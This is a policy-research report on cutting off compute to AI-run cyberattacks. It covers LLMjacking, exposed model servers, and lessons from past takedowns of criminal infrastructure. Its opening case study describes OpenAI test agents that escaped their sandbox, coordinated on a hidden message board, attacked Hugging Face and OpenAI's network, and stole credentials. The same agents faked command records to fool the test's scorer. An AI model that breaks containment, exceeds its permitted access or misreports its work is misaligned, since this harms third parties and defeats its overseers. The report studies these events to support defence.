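| June 27 | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5–6 | Staff found an administrator-level break-in at Artifactory and rebuilt the service | Hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
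| July 8–13 | Agents got back online and attacked Hugging Face | They kept their inference, although many runs ended on July 12 |
| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 UTC flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI locked away the model family's weights | The last copy found went offline on July 29 |

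Agents regained internet access just after midnight on July 8. OpenAI noticed about eleven and a half days later and took another five and a half hours to start stopping the runs. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They also gained full control of one of the underlying machines. An attacker with that much access may be able to interfere with the systems meant to detect it, so a slow cut-off can make the next cut-off harder.

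The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, six days before the shutdown on July 19. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended early on July 12 but could not establish why. Hugging Face might have locked the agents out, their runs might have finished, or both. There is no evidence that anyone deliberately withdrew inference to stop the attack while it was under way. The agents that OpenAI interrupted on July 19 were attacking OpenAI's own network, and some of them ran on a different model.

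OpenAI's earlier repairs are a small example of displacement. On July 5 and 6, it removed the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had used, and wiped their message board while rebuilding Artifactory. It then gave new agents the same tests on the same kind of infrastructure. The new agents reached the internet within about a day of the tests resuming and had a new message board later on July 8. Because OpenAI blocked routes to the internet without stopping the agents' inference, they had the chance to find other routes.

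### Why the owner was slow

In principle, OpenAI was better placed to detect and stop the attack than any ordinary compute provider. It controlled the models and could read every command and the reasoning that led to it, so it didn't have to infer anything from power draw or network traffic. It could also stop a run without a court order or a customer complaint. OpenAI still responded slowly, which suggests that a company able to see an attack may not notice it.

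Part of the explanation is that OpenAI wasn't using the information it had. Its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on agents that write code for its staff rather than on research tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but this incident is an easy test because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying it.

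The attack also resembled permitted work. A hacking test is supposed to produce scans and break-in attempts, so the alert on June 27 had an innocent explanation. Staff identified the message board and the agents' use of Artifactory to reach other parts of the network, but decided the run could continue. Compute providers have the same problem with professional security testers. But most companies don't run hacking tests, so the same scan from an accounting firm's server would be harder to explain as legitimate work.

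Information that some employees had also failed to reach the people making decisions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July 5 break-in did not know the message board existed and did not understand what communication between agents meant. Better detection alone would not have solved that problem, because somebody also had to recognise that the warnings were connected and have the authority to stop the tests.

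A limit on inference might have helped even without detection. The longer OpenAI let an agent reason, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board, and some agents had budgets far larger than OpenAI's public products allow. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An agent with a smaller budget would more often have run out of tokens before finding a way around an impossible task. But a limit would have conflicted with the purpose of the test, which was to measure what the models could do with a large budget.

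OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. If OpenAI meets these targets, inference would end about an hour after the monitor's first signal, including the 35-second shutdown described earlier. OpenAI had shown that it could pause a model when it recognised the problem. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case, made public on July 20, in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

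The evidence on detection comes almost entirely from OpenAI. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the investigation by Wijk and colleagues ended with the events of July 13 and did not cover OpenAI's response. OpenAI's account is more credible than one that recorded only successes because it includes embarrassing facts, such as the decision on June 27.

A human attacker who had hijacked a company's GPUs could be harder to catch than these agents were, because the attacker would have every reason to hide from the company's security staff. The agents did try to hide their cheating, and Wijk and colleagues found false records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

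### Which attacks become case reports

A developer can discover an attack that passes through its own API, close the attacker's accounts and publish a report, but it cannot monitor an attack that uses a self-hosted model. The victim may not realise that the attacker used AI. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covers the misuse of Google's Gemini models as well as tools from elsewhere, but Google can directly monitor only the use of Gemini.

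An invented example shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose attackers carry out 50 attacks through model APIs and 50 with self-hosted models. Providers detect and stop 20 of the API attacks and publish reports on ten of those. Victims recognise and report AI use in five of the self-hosted attacks, none of which a provider stopped. Providers then ended two-thirds of the attacks in the public record (ten of 15), but only a fifth of all the attacks (20 of 100).

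Some successes go unrecorded too. A developer that bans an account after three suspicious requests may have prevented an attack, but it has little to report and can't know what would have happened next. Leaving out such cases would make provider action look less effective than it is. This probably doesn't cancel out the larger bias, because these cases also come only from services where the provider can read the text, and they provide no evidence about attackers who host their own models.

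An account ban is uncertain evidence that an attacker was stopped, because it ends the use of only one account and the published reports rarely cover where the attacker went next for compute. Of the three attacks that used a hosted model, GTG-1002 is the only one where the public record clearly shows that the supplier discovered the attack itself. In the table below, "unknown" marks a question that the published accounts leave unanswered.

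| Case | Model | Whose compute | Who could see its use | Time to cut-off | What ended the attack | Did the attacker return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude | Anthropic's service | Anthropic | Unknown; bans over about ten days after detection | Account bans, by Anthropic's account | Unknown |
| Mexican government bodies | Claude and GPT models | Anthropic's and OpenAI's services | Each developer, for its own part | Unknown; at least a month of activity | Unknown; bans followed an outside firm's discovery | Unknown |
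| LAMEHUG | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | A service reached through Hugging Face | The model's host | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sygnia's cloud case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the attack took 72 hours | Unknown | Unknown |
| ARTEX intrusions | Depends on the user | Depends on the user | Depends on the source of compute | Unknown | Unknown; withdrawing the tool did not end its use | Copies still in use in late November 2026 |
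| Hugging Face | OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | OpenAI | Over 11 days from internet access to the first shutdowns | Hugging Face's containment; the role of runs ending on July 12 is unknown | Not at Hugging Face, as far as is known; agents attacked OpenAI's network until July 19 |

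## Field observations of stolen and unsupervised inference

Case reports trace attacks back from the victim, often without reaching the machine that ran the model. Security companies can also start with the computing power, by examining the bills of customers whose accounts thieves have used, setting up decoy model servers, and scanning the internet for real servers that accept requests from anyone. This work reveals much more about where attackers can get inference than about what they do with it.

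### The bills for stolen accounts

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on thefts that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during the year. The victims were companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. They used several cloud and model providers (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). In some cases the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some companies the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the thief's access (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*).

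Some earlier figures were hypothetical. The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024 and put the possible cost at up to $46,000 a day. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes that figure as a modelled worst case. Later in 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* raised the possible cost to over $100,000 a day for the newest models. Sysdig did observe 85,000 requests to Amazon's model service on July 11, 2024, according to CyberInsider. By 2026, real bills had reached the level Sysdig had calculated two years earlier.

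Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that many model providers set no limit on tokens and bill at intervals, so a thief can use an enormous number of tokens before the customer sees a bill. Providers meter use continuously, so they could alert the customer much sooner.

Mandiant's cases can't show how common LLMjacking is or what a typical theft costs. A company is more likely to hire outside investigators after losing $500,000 than after losing $500, so small thefts are probably missing from its cases.

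Identity checks don't help against stolen accounts. According to Okta, which sells login software, criminals trade stolen keys and session tokens (the codes that keep a user logged in), which often let the holder skip the login. The provider can still notice the jump in use and suspend the key.

### The October 2026 platform breaches

A thief who breaks into a company that stores credentials for many customers can steal all of those credentials at once. In October 2026, at least nine AI developer platforms, which host AI models or the software that customers build around them, disclosed break-ins. Three more incidents had become public by November 3. Read and McCarthy (2026) report in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* that the intruders looked for stored credentials, especially those that gave access to AI models. Three of the platforms saw signs of an attack by a swarm of AI agents.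 If agents can steal credentials in bulk, they can also replace the ones that defenders cut off.

The cloud-security company Wiz, where Read and McCarthy work, followed two of the stolen keys. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody tested both in a one-minute sweep of keys from several organisations. Over the next few days each key received only 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked. The thief then used one key to make about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, of which about 90% succeeded. Rate limits slowed only about 6% of the calls. The calls stopped when somebody secured the key.

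The thief first used this key in the test four days before the flood, so its time to cut-off was more than five days. About 720,000 calls succeeded. OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions in their attack on Hugging Face, so if each action needs one call, this key could have supplied about 40 attacks of that length.

The first warning sign was a change of location. Until the theft, the keys' heavy traffic had come from the breached platform's own servers, but the thief's test call came from a home internet connection. That would mean little for an employee's password, since people work from home, but it is suspicious for a key that only software uses. A provider that had blocked that first call would have stopped the thief four days before the surge in traffic.

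Keys that leak in public seem to stop working much sooner. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein collected 647 AI keys from files people had uploaded to a malware-scanning service and found that about 99.5% no longer worked. Fishbein suspects that providers search the service for their own keys and cancel them automatically. Many of the files were old, so some keys may have expired. Even so, the contrast with Wiz's case suggests that providers are better at cancelling keys they can find themselves than keys that change hands privately.

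### Resale and attacks

Most reports of LLMjacking concern people who want to sell inference or use it for free. Google has observed some criminals stealing access and others running gateways, known as LLM mixers, that pool and resell it. One such service offers unlimited use, according to *The LLMJacked cloud bill is affecting SA organisations* (Juma, 2026). Pillar Security documented a similar operation that searched for exposed AI services, checked that they worked and sold access to them.

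Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that the average underground price of accounts for Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools more than doubled in 2026. Google attributes the increase to demand, but prices would also rise if providers were closing stolen accounts faster and leaving sellers with fewer to offer. The two explanations have opposite implications for defenders, and telling them apart would require figures on the number of accounts sold.

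Many buyers have no interest in hacking. In 2024 Sysdig found that buyers included people banned by a model provider and users in sanctioned countries. Two of the platforms in the October breaches blamed attempts at distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and it can require a vast number of prompts.

A reseller can still supply attackers, knowingly or not. SOCRadar notes that Mandiant has named the China-linked hacking group UNC5673 as a user of two relay programs that resellers also use. These programs have legitimate uses, so this doesn't prove that the group bought stolen inference. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru has found more than 10,000 relay servers that hide malicious AI use originating in China. A relay hides the customer's identity by passing requests on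 to a model elsewhere, so it adds no computing power for inference.

Spending alerts work well against the resale of stolen inference but poorly against a hacker who steals only enough for one attack. Resellers earn more the more they sell, so they create the jumps in use that providers look for. An attack agent needs far less. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success on AISI's Zero Energy range was $168, and at that rate $100,000 of stolen inference would pay for almost 600 successful attacks. If the stolen account is for a model API, the provider may still recognise the attack from the text sent to and from the model.

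### AI inside breached clouds

Some attackers also avoid the API. In September 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group published *From Prompting to Autonomy*, which covers hackers' use of AI in the second quarter of the year. It describes suspected activity by UNC6508, a China-linked group that spies on academic, medical and military research institutions. The group appears to have run open-weight models inside cloud environments it had broken into, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). This kept its prompts off commercial APIs, where a supplier might have read them. It also gave the group its victims' computing power, as Ticong (2026) points out in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*.

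SiliconANGLE's account does not specify what the models did or how much hardware they used. A spying group might want a model to choose its next break-in or, just as plausibly, to translate and sort stolen documents. The case is therefore better evidence that state-linked hackers want to escape API monitoring than that they run attack agents on stolen GPUs. The group may also have had its own hardware at home, in which case it still saw some advantage in using the victims' machines, perhaps because the stolen files were already there.

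The cloud provider still knows which GPUs the account is using, and the victim can inspect its own machines. Whether either would notice unauthorized use depends on how the victim normally uses GPUs. Eight busy GPUs would stand out at a law firm but could go unnoticed at a medical research institute that starts and stops AI jobs every day.

The same Google report describes a theft in April 2026 that the provider had a better chance to stop. An intruder used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud account, turned on its AI services and started GPU machines at the company's expense. The intruder then asked for a higher GPU quota. A provider can hold such a request until it has contacted the account's owner through a channel the intruder doesn't control, such as a phone number already on file. This check would do little against a thief who stays within the victim's existing quota.

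Attackers who launch an attack from a breached cloud may be running their model elsewhere. In another case from the report, attackers broke into an organisation's cloud and sent their traffic from its addresses, so it looked legitimate. They then used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. Shutting down the victim's cloud would have removed their relay, but not necessarily their model.

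In September Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous series of attack steps used on a real target. On November 17 it announced that autonomous attacks had arrived, according to *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, 2026). Attackers now use AI to study software updates, identify the flaw each one fixes and build an attack on that flaw without human involvement. This work runs continuously, which gives attackers more reason to want unmetered inference.

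### Model servers that anyone can use

People who run open-weight models on their own machines sometimes leave them open to the internet without a password. Over 293 days, *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS (SentinelOne's research team) and the scanning company Censys, looked for servers running one popular program.

| Servers found | Number |
|---|---|
| Open at least once | 175,108 |
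| Open persistently | About 23,000 |
| Highly capable, and online 87% of the time on average | About 5,000 |

Other reports usually repeat the first number, but 36% of those servers appeared only once. The last number is more useful for estimating what an attacker could rely on, and it implies about 4,350 capable servers online at any moment. The total may have grown since then. Borecraft cites a May 2026 estimate by the security company Cyera of about 300,000 open servers.

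The most common models were small, with 8 to 14 billion weights, and most were compressed to half a byte per weight. A 14-billion-weight model in that form takes up 7 GB, compared with 1,400 GB for Kimi K3. Fishbein scanned about 4,500 servers running a wider range of AI software and found some with much better chips. The servers running one image-generation program had about 4,300 GB of GPU memory in total, as much as 54 H100s. That would hold three copies of Kimi K3 if the memory were in one place, but it is spread across separate machines.

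A scan can show that a server responds, but not who else is using it. Decoy servers can partly show this. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs, a security research group, caught three operators trying to use its decoys to power offensive tools. Two had connected automated penetration-testing software, and the third had connected a coding agent instructed never to refuse. Only one had a real target, a French auction site, and Zenity Labs blocked that attempt.

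Sysdig captured a more developed tool on June 12, 2026. Somebody was using an open model server, which Sysdig could observe, to do the reasoning for an automated hacking program. The program used the server for about eight and a half hours, then for another six and a half two days later. It identified the software on a target, matched it to known weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, and searched captured files for passwords. New stages appeared during the first day, so the author was evidently still building it.

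Clark's account of this case also shows how a program can make up for a limited model. The program divided the work into narrow tasks and required answers in a fixed format, and in one version separate software checked whether an exploit had worked. Several of the models it requested had only 4 to 8 billion weights. Incalmo, the software that let smaller models outperform larger ones on simulated networks, divides work in a similar way.

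The program also requested three commercial models that the server could not have hosted. Clark infers that the author had simply switched the program from paid APIs to a free server. This looks like displacement, although there is no sign that a provider had closed the author's account. It also suggests that moving an attack tool from a monitored source to an unmonitored one takes very little effort.

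But Sysdig did not catch an attack on a real victim. Every target was on a private network, some were practice applications that the author had set up, and Clark accepts that the program may have a legitimate purpose. Using somebody else's server without permission is still theft. Together with Zenity Labs' three cases, the capture shows that people connect attack tools to open servers, but not how often they do it, and careful attackers may be better at avoiding decoys.

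The owner of an open server could see more than almost any compute provider could. Sysdig and Zenity Labs could both read the attackers' full instructions, because every call included them. But a real owner who has left a server open probably doesn't read its logs, and Clark expects such owners to notice extra load at most.

Owners can easily close a server to strangers once they know it is open, but reaching them is harder. SentinelLABS found that the largest cloud companies, which can warn a customer or disable a machine, hosted 32% of the servers. Another 32% were on home and telecommunications networks, where often only the owner can act, and SentinelLABS could not categorize 16%. Even if defenders closed nine out of ten of the 5,000 capable servers, more than 400 would still be online at any moment. For now, the weakness of the models on these servers probably limits attackers more than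 any control does.

### Marketplaces, hijacked networks and private hardware

Marketplaces that rent out GPUs for cryptocurrency offer better hardware. Hyperbolic has advertised hundreds of H100s, which would be enough to run several copies of Kimi K3. A marketplace can cut off a customer even if it has little proof of who they are, but it would usually need an outside complaint to know which customer to cut off.

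Fishbein describes a different kind of cryptocurrency service, in which a middleman pays for an account with an ordinary model provider on the customer's behalf. The provider never learns who the customer is, but it can still read the text and ban the account. Fishbein expects such accounts to be cheap to replace. A provider that recognised the middleman's payments could close all of its accounts at once, or make the middleman check its customers.

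Networks of hijacked computers have plenty of total memory, but they are better suited to running small models than large ones. Suppose an attacker controls 10,000 home computers with 8 GB of graphics memory each. Their combined 80,000 GB would hold 57 copies of Kimi K3, but each copy would be split across at least 175 machines, and generating each token would require passing data through all of them in turn. If each step took 30 milliseconds, one token would take more than five seconds and a 500-token reply about 44 minutes. The same computers could each run a separate small model at a reasonable speed, giving the attacker thousands of weak agents instead of a few strong ones. No compute provider could stop this by closing an account, but the computers' owners can remove the malware, and internet companies can block the connections that control it.

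An attacker who buys hardware avoids a provider's identity checks and usage monitoring. At the H100's release price, the 24 chips needed to run one copy of Kimi K3 would cost $816,000, excluding the servers. Export rules and sellers' records apply only up to the sale, and the scale of smuggling into China suggests that many chips get past them.

Investigators are also least likely to observe inference on private hardware. Stolen accounts produce bills and open servers respond to scans, but a private machine that accepts no outside requests does neither. The lack of field reports about such machines is therefore not evidence that attackers rarely use them. Defenders can still block the attack traffic, but they can't shut down the model directing the attack.

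## What earlier takedowns of criminal infrastructure achieved

Nobody has yet measured the effect of a campaign to deny compute to attack agents. The closest evidence comes from cases where police or companies cut criminals off from something else they depended on, such as web hosting, domain names or card payments, and researchers measured crime before and after.

### McColo and the return of spam

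In 2008 most spam came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals direct through control servers. Six major botnets had control servers at McColo, a hosting company in California. Complaints to McColo achieved nothing, but on November 11 its two internet suppliers disconnected it after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). The hijacked computers were still running, but they stopped sending spam because they no longer received instructions, much as an attack agent's implants would sit idle without its model.

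The disconnection had such a large effect because spam had become concentrated. According to eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*, three of these botnets had been sending nearly 70% of the world's spam. Google's *2008: The year in spam* (2009) reports a 70% drop in spam. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, saw a drop of about 60%, while other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus suspects that the lowest figures came from companies that counted only the email their blocklists had let through.

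Clayton checked the drop in spam at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, using seven weeks of email from before and after the disconnection. Spam fell while ordinary email held fairly steady. But the size of the fall differed greatly between the provider's filters. One that rejected messages to non-existent addresses went from blocking up to 900,000 on some days to about 50,000 a day. A drop in AI-run attacks could also look much larger to one observer than to another.

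Another network company reconnected McColo for a few hours, during which the botnets resumed sending spam. McColo then went offline again, but spam began to rise after two weeks and recovered fully after four months, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). If a 70% drop shrinks steadily to nothing over four months, it prevents about six weeks' worth of spam.

The spammers also seem to have learned from the loss. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggests that they were building sturdier botnets, or holding back to avoid drawing attention to their new hosts. Later disconnections achieved less. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in under a month after the host 3FN went down, and in two days after another host, Real Host, did. Adaptation is probably only part of the explanation, because those hosts may have mattered less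 to spammers. Defenders then attacked the botnets themselves, but spammers bought or rented others, and in early 2010 spam was 6% higher than a year earlier.

### Services that sell denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and customers need no technical skill. Some booters resell capacity from larger ones, much as some sellers of AI access resell other people's inference.

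Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, estimated how many attacks police action had prevented. They counted attacks with decoy machines that booters unknowingly used to bounce traffic at victims. A statistical model predicted the number of attacks each week from the long-term trend and the time of year, and they compared this with the actual number:

ln(expected attacks) = trend + season + effect of the event

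percentage fall = 100 × (1 − *e*^effect)

In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. Attacks fell to an estimated 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. The operation closed two of the three largest booters, and the third gained about 60% of the market. Growth resumed in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) also found an immediate effect in traffic data from an internet exchange and two internet providers, but the total number of booter domains kept rising.

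Taking down a single large booter achieved less. In April 2018 police seized Webstresser, then the largest booter, and arrested its alleged administrators in four countries. Attacks fell by 21% for three weeks. Closing a marketplace had a longer effect. In October 2016 HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section and banned booter advertisements. Attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks because customers had more trouble finding a booter that worked, even though none had lost its servers.

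Collier and colleagues looked for unusual dips in attacks and then matched them to known events, so they could have credited the police with a fall that had another cause. Differences between countries ease this concern somewhat. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in Germany and the United States but more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

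In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues used four independent sets of attack data to study a larger campaign. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, half of all those operating. Attacks fell by 20–40%, but for no more than about six weeks. The seizures' effect may have been smaller, since attacks often dip around Christmas. Of the 48 booters, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. The returning sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. Attacks still recovered, as new small booters opened and the two largest, which accounted for over half of the attacks booters reported, had escaped seizure.

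In May 2023 the police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours, and attacks did not clearly fall. Their operators had also become less dependent on American companies. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second.

### Emotet and Operation Endgame

Emotet was a botnet that spread through malicious emails and sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over its servers, and Ukrainian police arrested two suspected operators. In April the police used the captured servers to remove the malware from infected machines. Emotet's operators therefore had to rebuild the network, whereas the spammers had only needed to reconnect theirs after McColo. They returned in November 2021, ten months after the takedown, with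 the help of TrickBot, another botnet, which installed Emotet on computers it already controlled. Emotet's customers could buy access from other criminals in the meantime, so total crime may have fallen by less, and for a shorter time, than Emotet's own activity.

Since May 2024, European and American police have repeatedly targeted such networks in Operation Endgame. In June 2026 they acted against three, SocGholish, Amadey and StealC, and recovered 27 million stolen logins (Fadilpašić, 2026, *27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered*). In November they targeted StealC again, along with Gootloader and CastleRAT, and found another 6.4 million stolen credentials (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). StealC had evidently survived the June operation or recovered from it within five months.

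Zorz (2026) reports in *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* that police seized 235 servers in November. The Dutch police report in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) that the operation against Gootloader seized 218 domains and cleaned 681 infected websites. These figures measure police work, not its effect on crime. The booter studies found that seizing 11 booters in May 2023 had no visible effect on attacks.

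Some botnets, such as Sality, have no equivalent of McColo because their infected machines pass messages directly to one another. American authorities and Europol disrupted Sality, which controlled up to a million machines at its peak, in August 2026. Investigators had to redirect the machines' traffic away from the criminals, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). An AI worm that runs its model on captured computers, like the one Guan and colleagues built, would present a similar problem.

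### Hosts that shelter criminals

After the McColo takedown, many criminals turned to "bulletproof" hosts, which charge extra to ignore complaints and police requests. One of them, Virtualine, received almost a fifth of the criminal payments to such hosts that researchers tracked in 2026 (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*). In October, the FBI seized Virtualine's main domain (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026, *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation*).

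What happened to the seized booters suggests that losing a domain won't stop Virtualine for long. Virtualine already traded under at least five other names (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). The seizure may still deter customers, who can't be sure that a replacement site is genuine or that the police aren't watching it.

Authorities have also begun to follow one kind of action with another. In May 2026 European police took down the servers of First VPN Service, which hid the locations of ransomware gangs. In July the United States sanctioned the company and its administrator, freezing any American assets and banning transactions with them (SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs*, 2026). Replacing the servers won't lift those sanctions. The same month, American prosecutors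 unsealed charges against three Russians who ran bulletproof hosting services, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*. Charges restrict where people can safely travel, but don't stop them from working unless somebody arrests them.

### Finding the supplier that criminals can't replace

Most of these operations targeted whatever the police could reach. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, instead worked out which supplier spammers could least afford to lose. Over three months in 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam, traced the companies behind the advertised shops and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, fake luxury goods and software. For each kind of supplier, they calculated how much of the spam business would stop if defenders shut down the largest few. They judged the damage to the spammers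 by a simple sum:

damage = cost of replacing the supplier + income lost in the meantime

A spammer who lost a server could choose from thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers, and a new domain cost under a dollar. Spammers had these alternatives even though their business looked concentrated at almost every stage. One registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains, and over 80% of the spam led to sites at 100 internet addresses.

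By contrast, three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spammers' goods. Few banks knowingly accepted such risky business, and opening an account with a new one required fees, background checks and a wait of at least several days. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that the banks were the most critical link, but didn't test what would happen if the banks closed the spammers' accounts.

A later payment cut-off gives some support to their conclusion. Collier and colleagues cite research which found that, when PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid vDOS, a large booter, through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Even so, vDOS probably remained profitable until the police arrested its operators.

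### What made some takedowns last

The cases differ in so many ways that they can only suggest what makes an effect last.

| Action | Measured fall | How long it lasted | Where the activity went |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo disconnected, 2008 | 60–70% of spam | Four months | Rebuilt botnets |
| HackForums' booter market closed, 2016 | 30% of attacks | 13 weeks | Partly to a new forum |
| Webstresser seized, April 2018 | 21% of attacks | Three weeks | Other booters, some of them new |
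| 15 booter domains seized, December 2018 | 32% of attacks | Ten weeks | Mostly the largest surviving booter |
| 48 booters seized, December 2022 | 20–40% of attacks | About six weeks | Probably new small booters |
| 11 booters seized, May 2023 | No clear fall | – | The same booters at new addresses |
| Emotet taken over, 2021 | Not measured | Ten months until its return | Probably other malware networks |

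The effect of a takedown seems to depend more on which substitutes remain than on how many targets are seized. Seizing 15 domains in 2018 had a longer-lasting effect than seizing 49 in 2022, perhaps because the 2018 operation removed two of the three largest booters, while in 2022 the two largest survived. Replacement time also seems to matter. Booter operators can set up a new domain in hours, whereas Emotet's operators had to infect their victims again.

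Repeated takedowns have a mixed record. Vu and colleagues found that some operators gave up after the first wave and that people on hacking forums came to see the business as riskier. But the operators who remained were more committed and better prepared. Operators of the nine booters that police seized twice typically needed only an hour to get a newly registered domain working after the second seizure. Domains are cheap to replace, and repeated takedowns probably work best when each loss is expensive.

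The case for arrests is the weakest. An operator in prison can't restart a service the next day, but the effect of the Webstresser takedown didn't last despite the arrests. In most of the other operations, arrests and seizures happened together, so their effects are hard to separate. The deepest fall in Collier and colleagues' data, 40% for eight weeks, came after a court sentenced one of the creators of the Mirai botnet in October 2018. But other disruptions happened at about the same time, and the effect varied widely between countries. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicised court cases have no consistent effect.

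### How well the comparison fits compute

Whether compute works as a chokepoint depends on how quickly and cheaply an attacker can replace a lost source. The share of AI compute that five companies own, 71%, is as poor a measure of an attacker's alternatives as the 100 addresses in Levchenko and colleagues' study were of a spammer's.

For an attacker who self-hosts a large model, compute is harder to replace than web hosting. Each time the attacker was forced to move a copy of Kimi K3, they would waste around $216, because 24 H100s at $3 an hour each would sit idle for the three hours it takes to copy the model. That is far more than the price of a domain, but hardly enough to deter a criminal who expects a large ransom. The banks were hard to replace mainly because they investigated new customers before accepting them. GPU providers could cause a similar delay if they took several days to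 check anyone who wants to rent several servers at once.

Stolen accounts would let many attackers avoid that delay. The two Endgame operations of 2026 found about 33 million stolen logins in total. Most of these are probably unrelated to AI, and the two sets may overlap. But if even one login in 10,000 opened an account with usable AI access, that would be more than 3,000 accounts. An attacker using a model API could switch from one account to the next in minutes.

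The biggest difference is timing. Spammers and booters run continuous businesses, so a takedown still prevents crime even if it takes months to prepare. In Virtualine's case, authorities in several countries sent complaints in January, nine months before the seizure. The AI-run attack that Sygnia investigated was over in 72 hours. Police can make future attacks harder by shutting down a host, but only a provider that acts within hours can stop an attack already under way.

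A lone attacker also has no customers to lose, and an attack agent works just as well on a new server. The booters that returned struggled because most of their visitors did not follow them to the new address. Resellers of stolen AI access are much more like booters, because they need customers who can find and trust them. Closing several large resellers at once might well reduce the supply of stolen access for some weeks, as the 2018 seizures did for booters.

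McColo's internet suppliers could disconnect the whole company because so much of its business was criminal, but disconnecting a large cloud such as Amazon's to stop one customer would be absurd. A GPU firm that knowingly sheltered attackers would be a better target.

Anyone who tried such a campaign would also struggle to tell whether it had worked. The booter researchers had years of weekly attack counts from decoy machines, so they could estimate how many attacks would have occurred without police action. No comparable count of AI-run attacks exists. Decoy model servers could provide a partial count if researchers ran them long enough before a takedown, but they would miss attackers who use stolen accounts or their own hardware.

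## The legal record: rules on who may rent computing power

The law has had little influence so far on whether a compute provider cuts off an attacker within hours. The United States began work in 2021 on a rule that would make cloud companies check their foreign customers' identities, but has not finished it. The American rules in force mostly control who may obtain AI chips, and they mainly target Chinese AI developers, not hackers. China already requires identity checks for cloud services in general.

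### From an order about hackers to an unfinished rule

On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring identity checks on customers of infrastructure as a service, which is the rental of servers, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. The order, *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, lists the records providers would have to keep, including national identification numbers and details of any cryptocurrency wallet.

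The Commerce Department took three years to publish its proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Much of the bureau's concern was that foreign hackers could quickly move to replacement servers from American providers after an attack, and that resellers abroad might not know who the hackers were.

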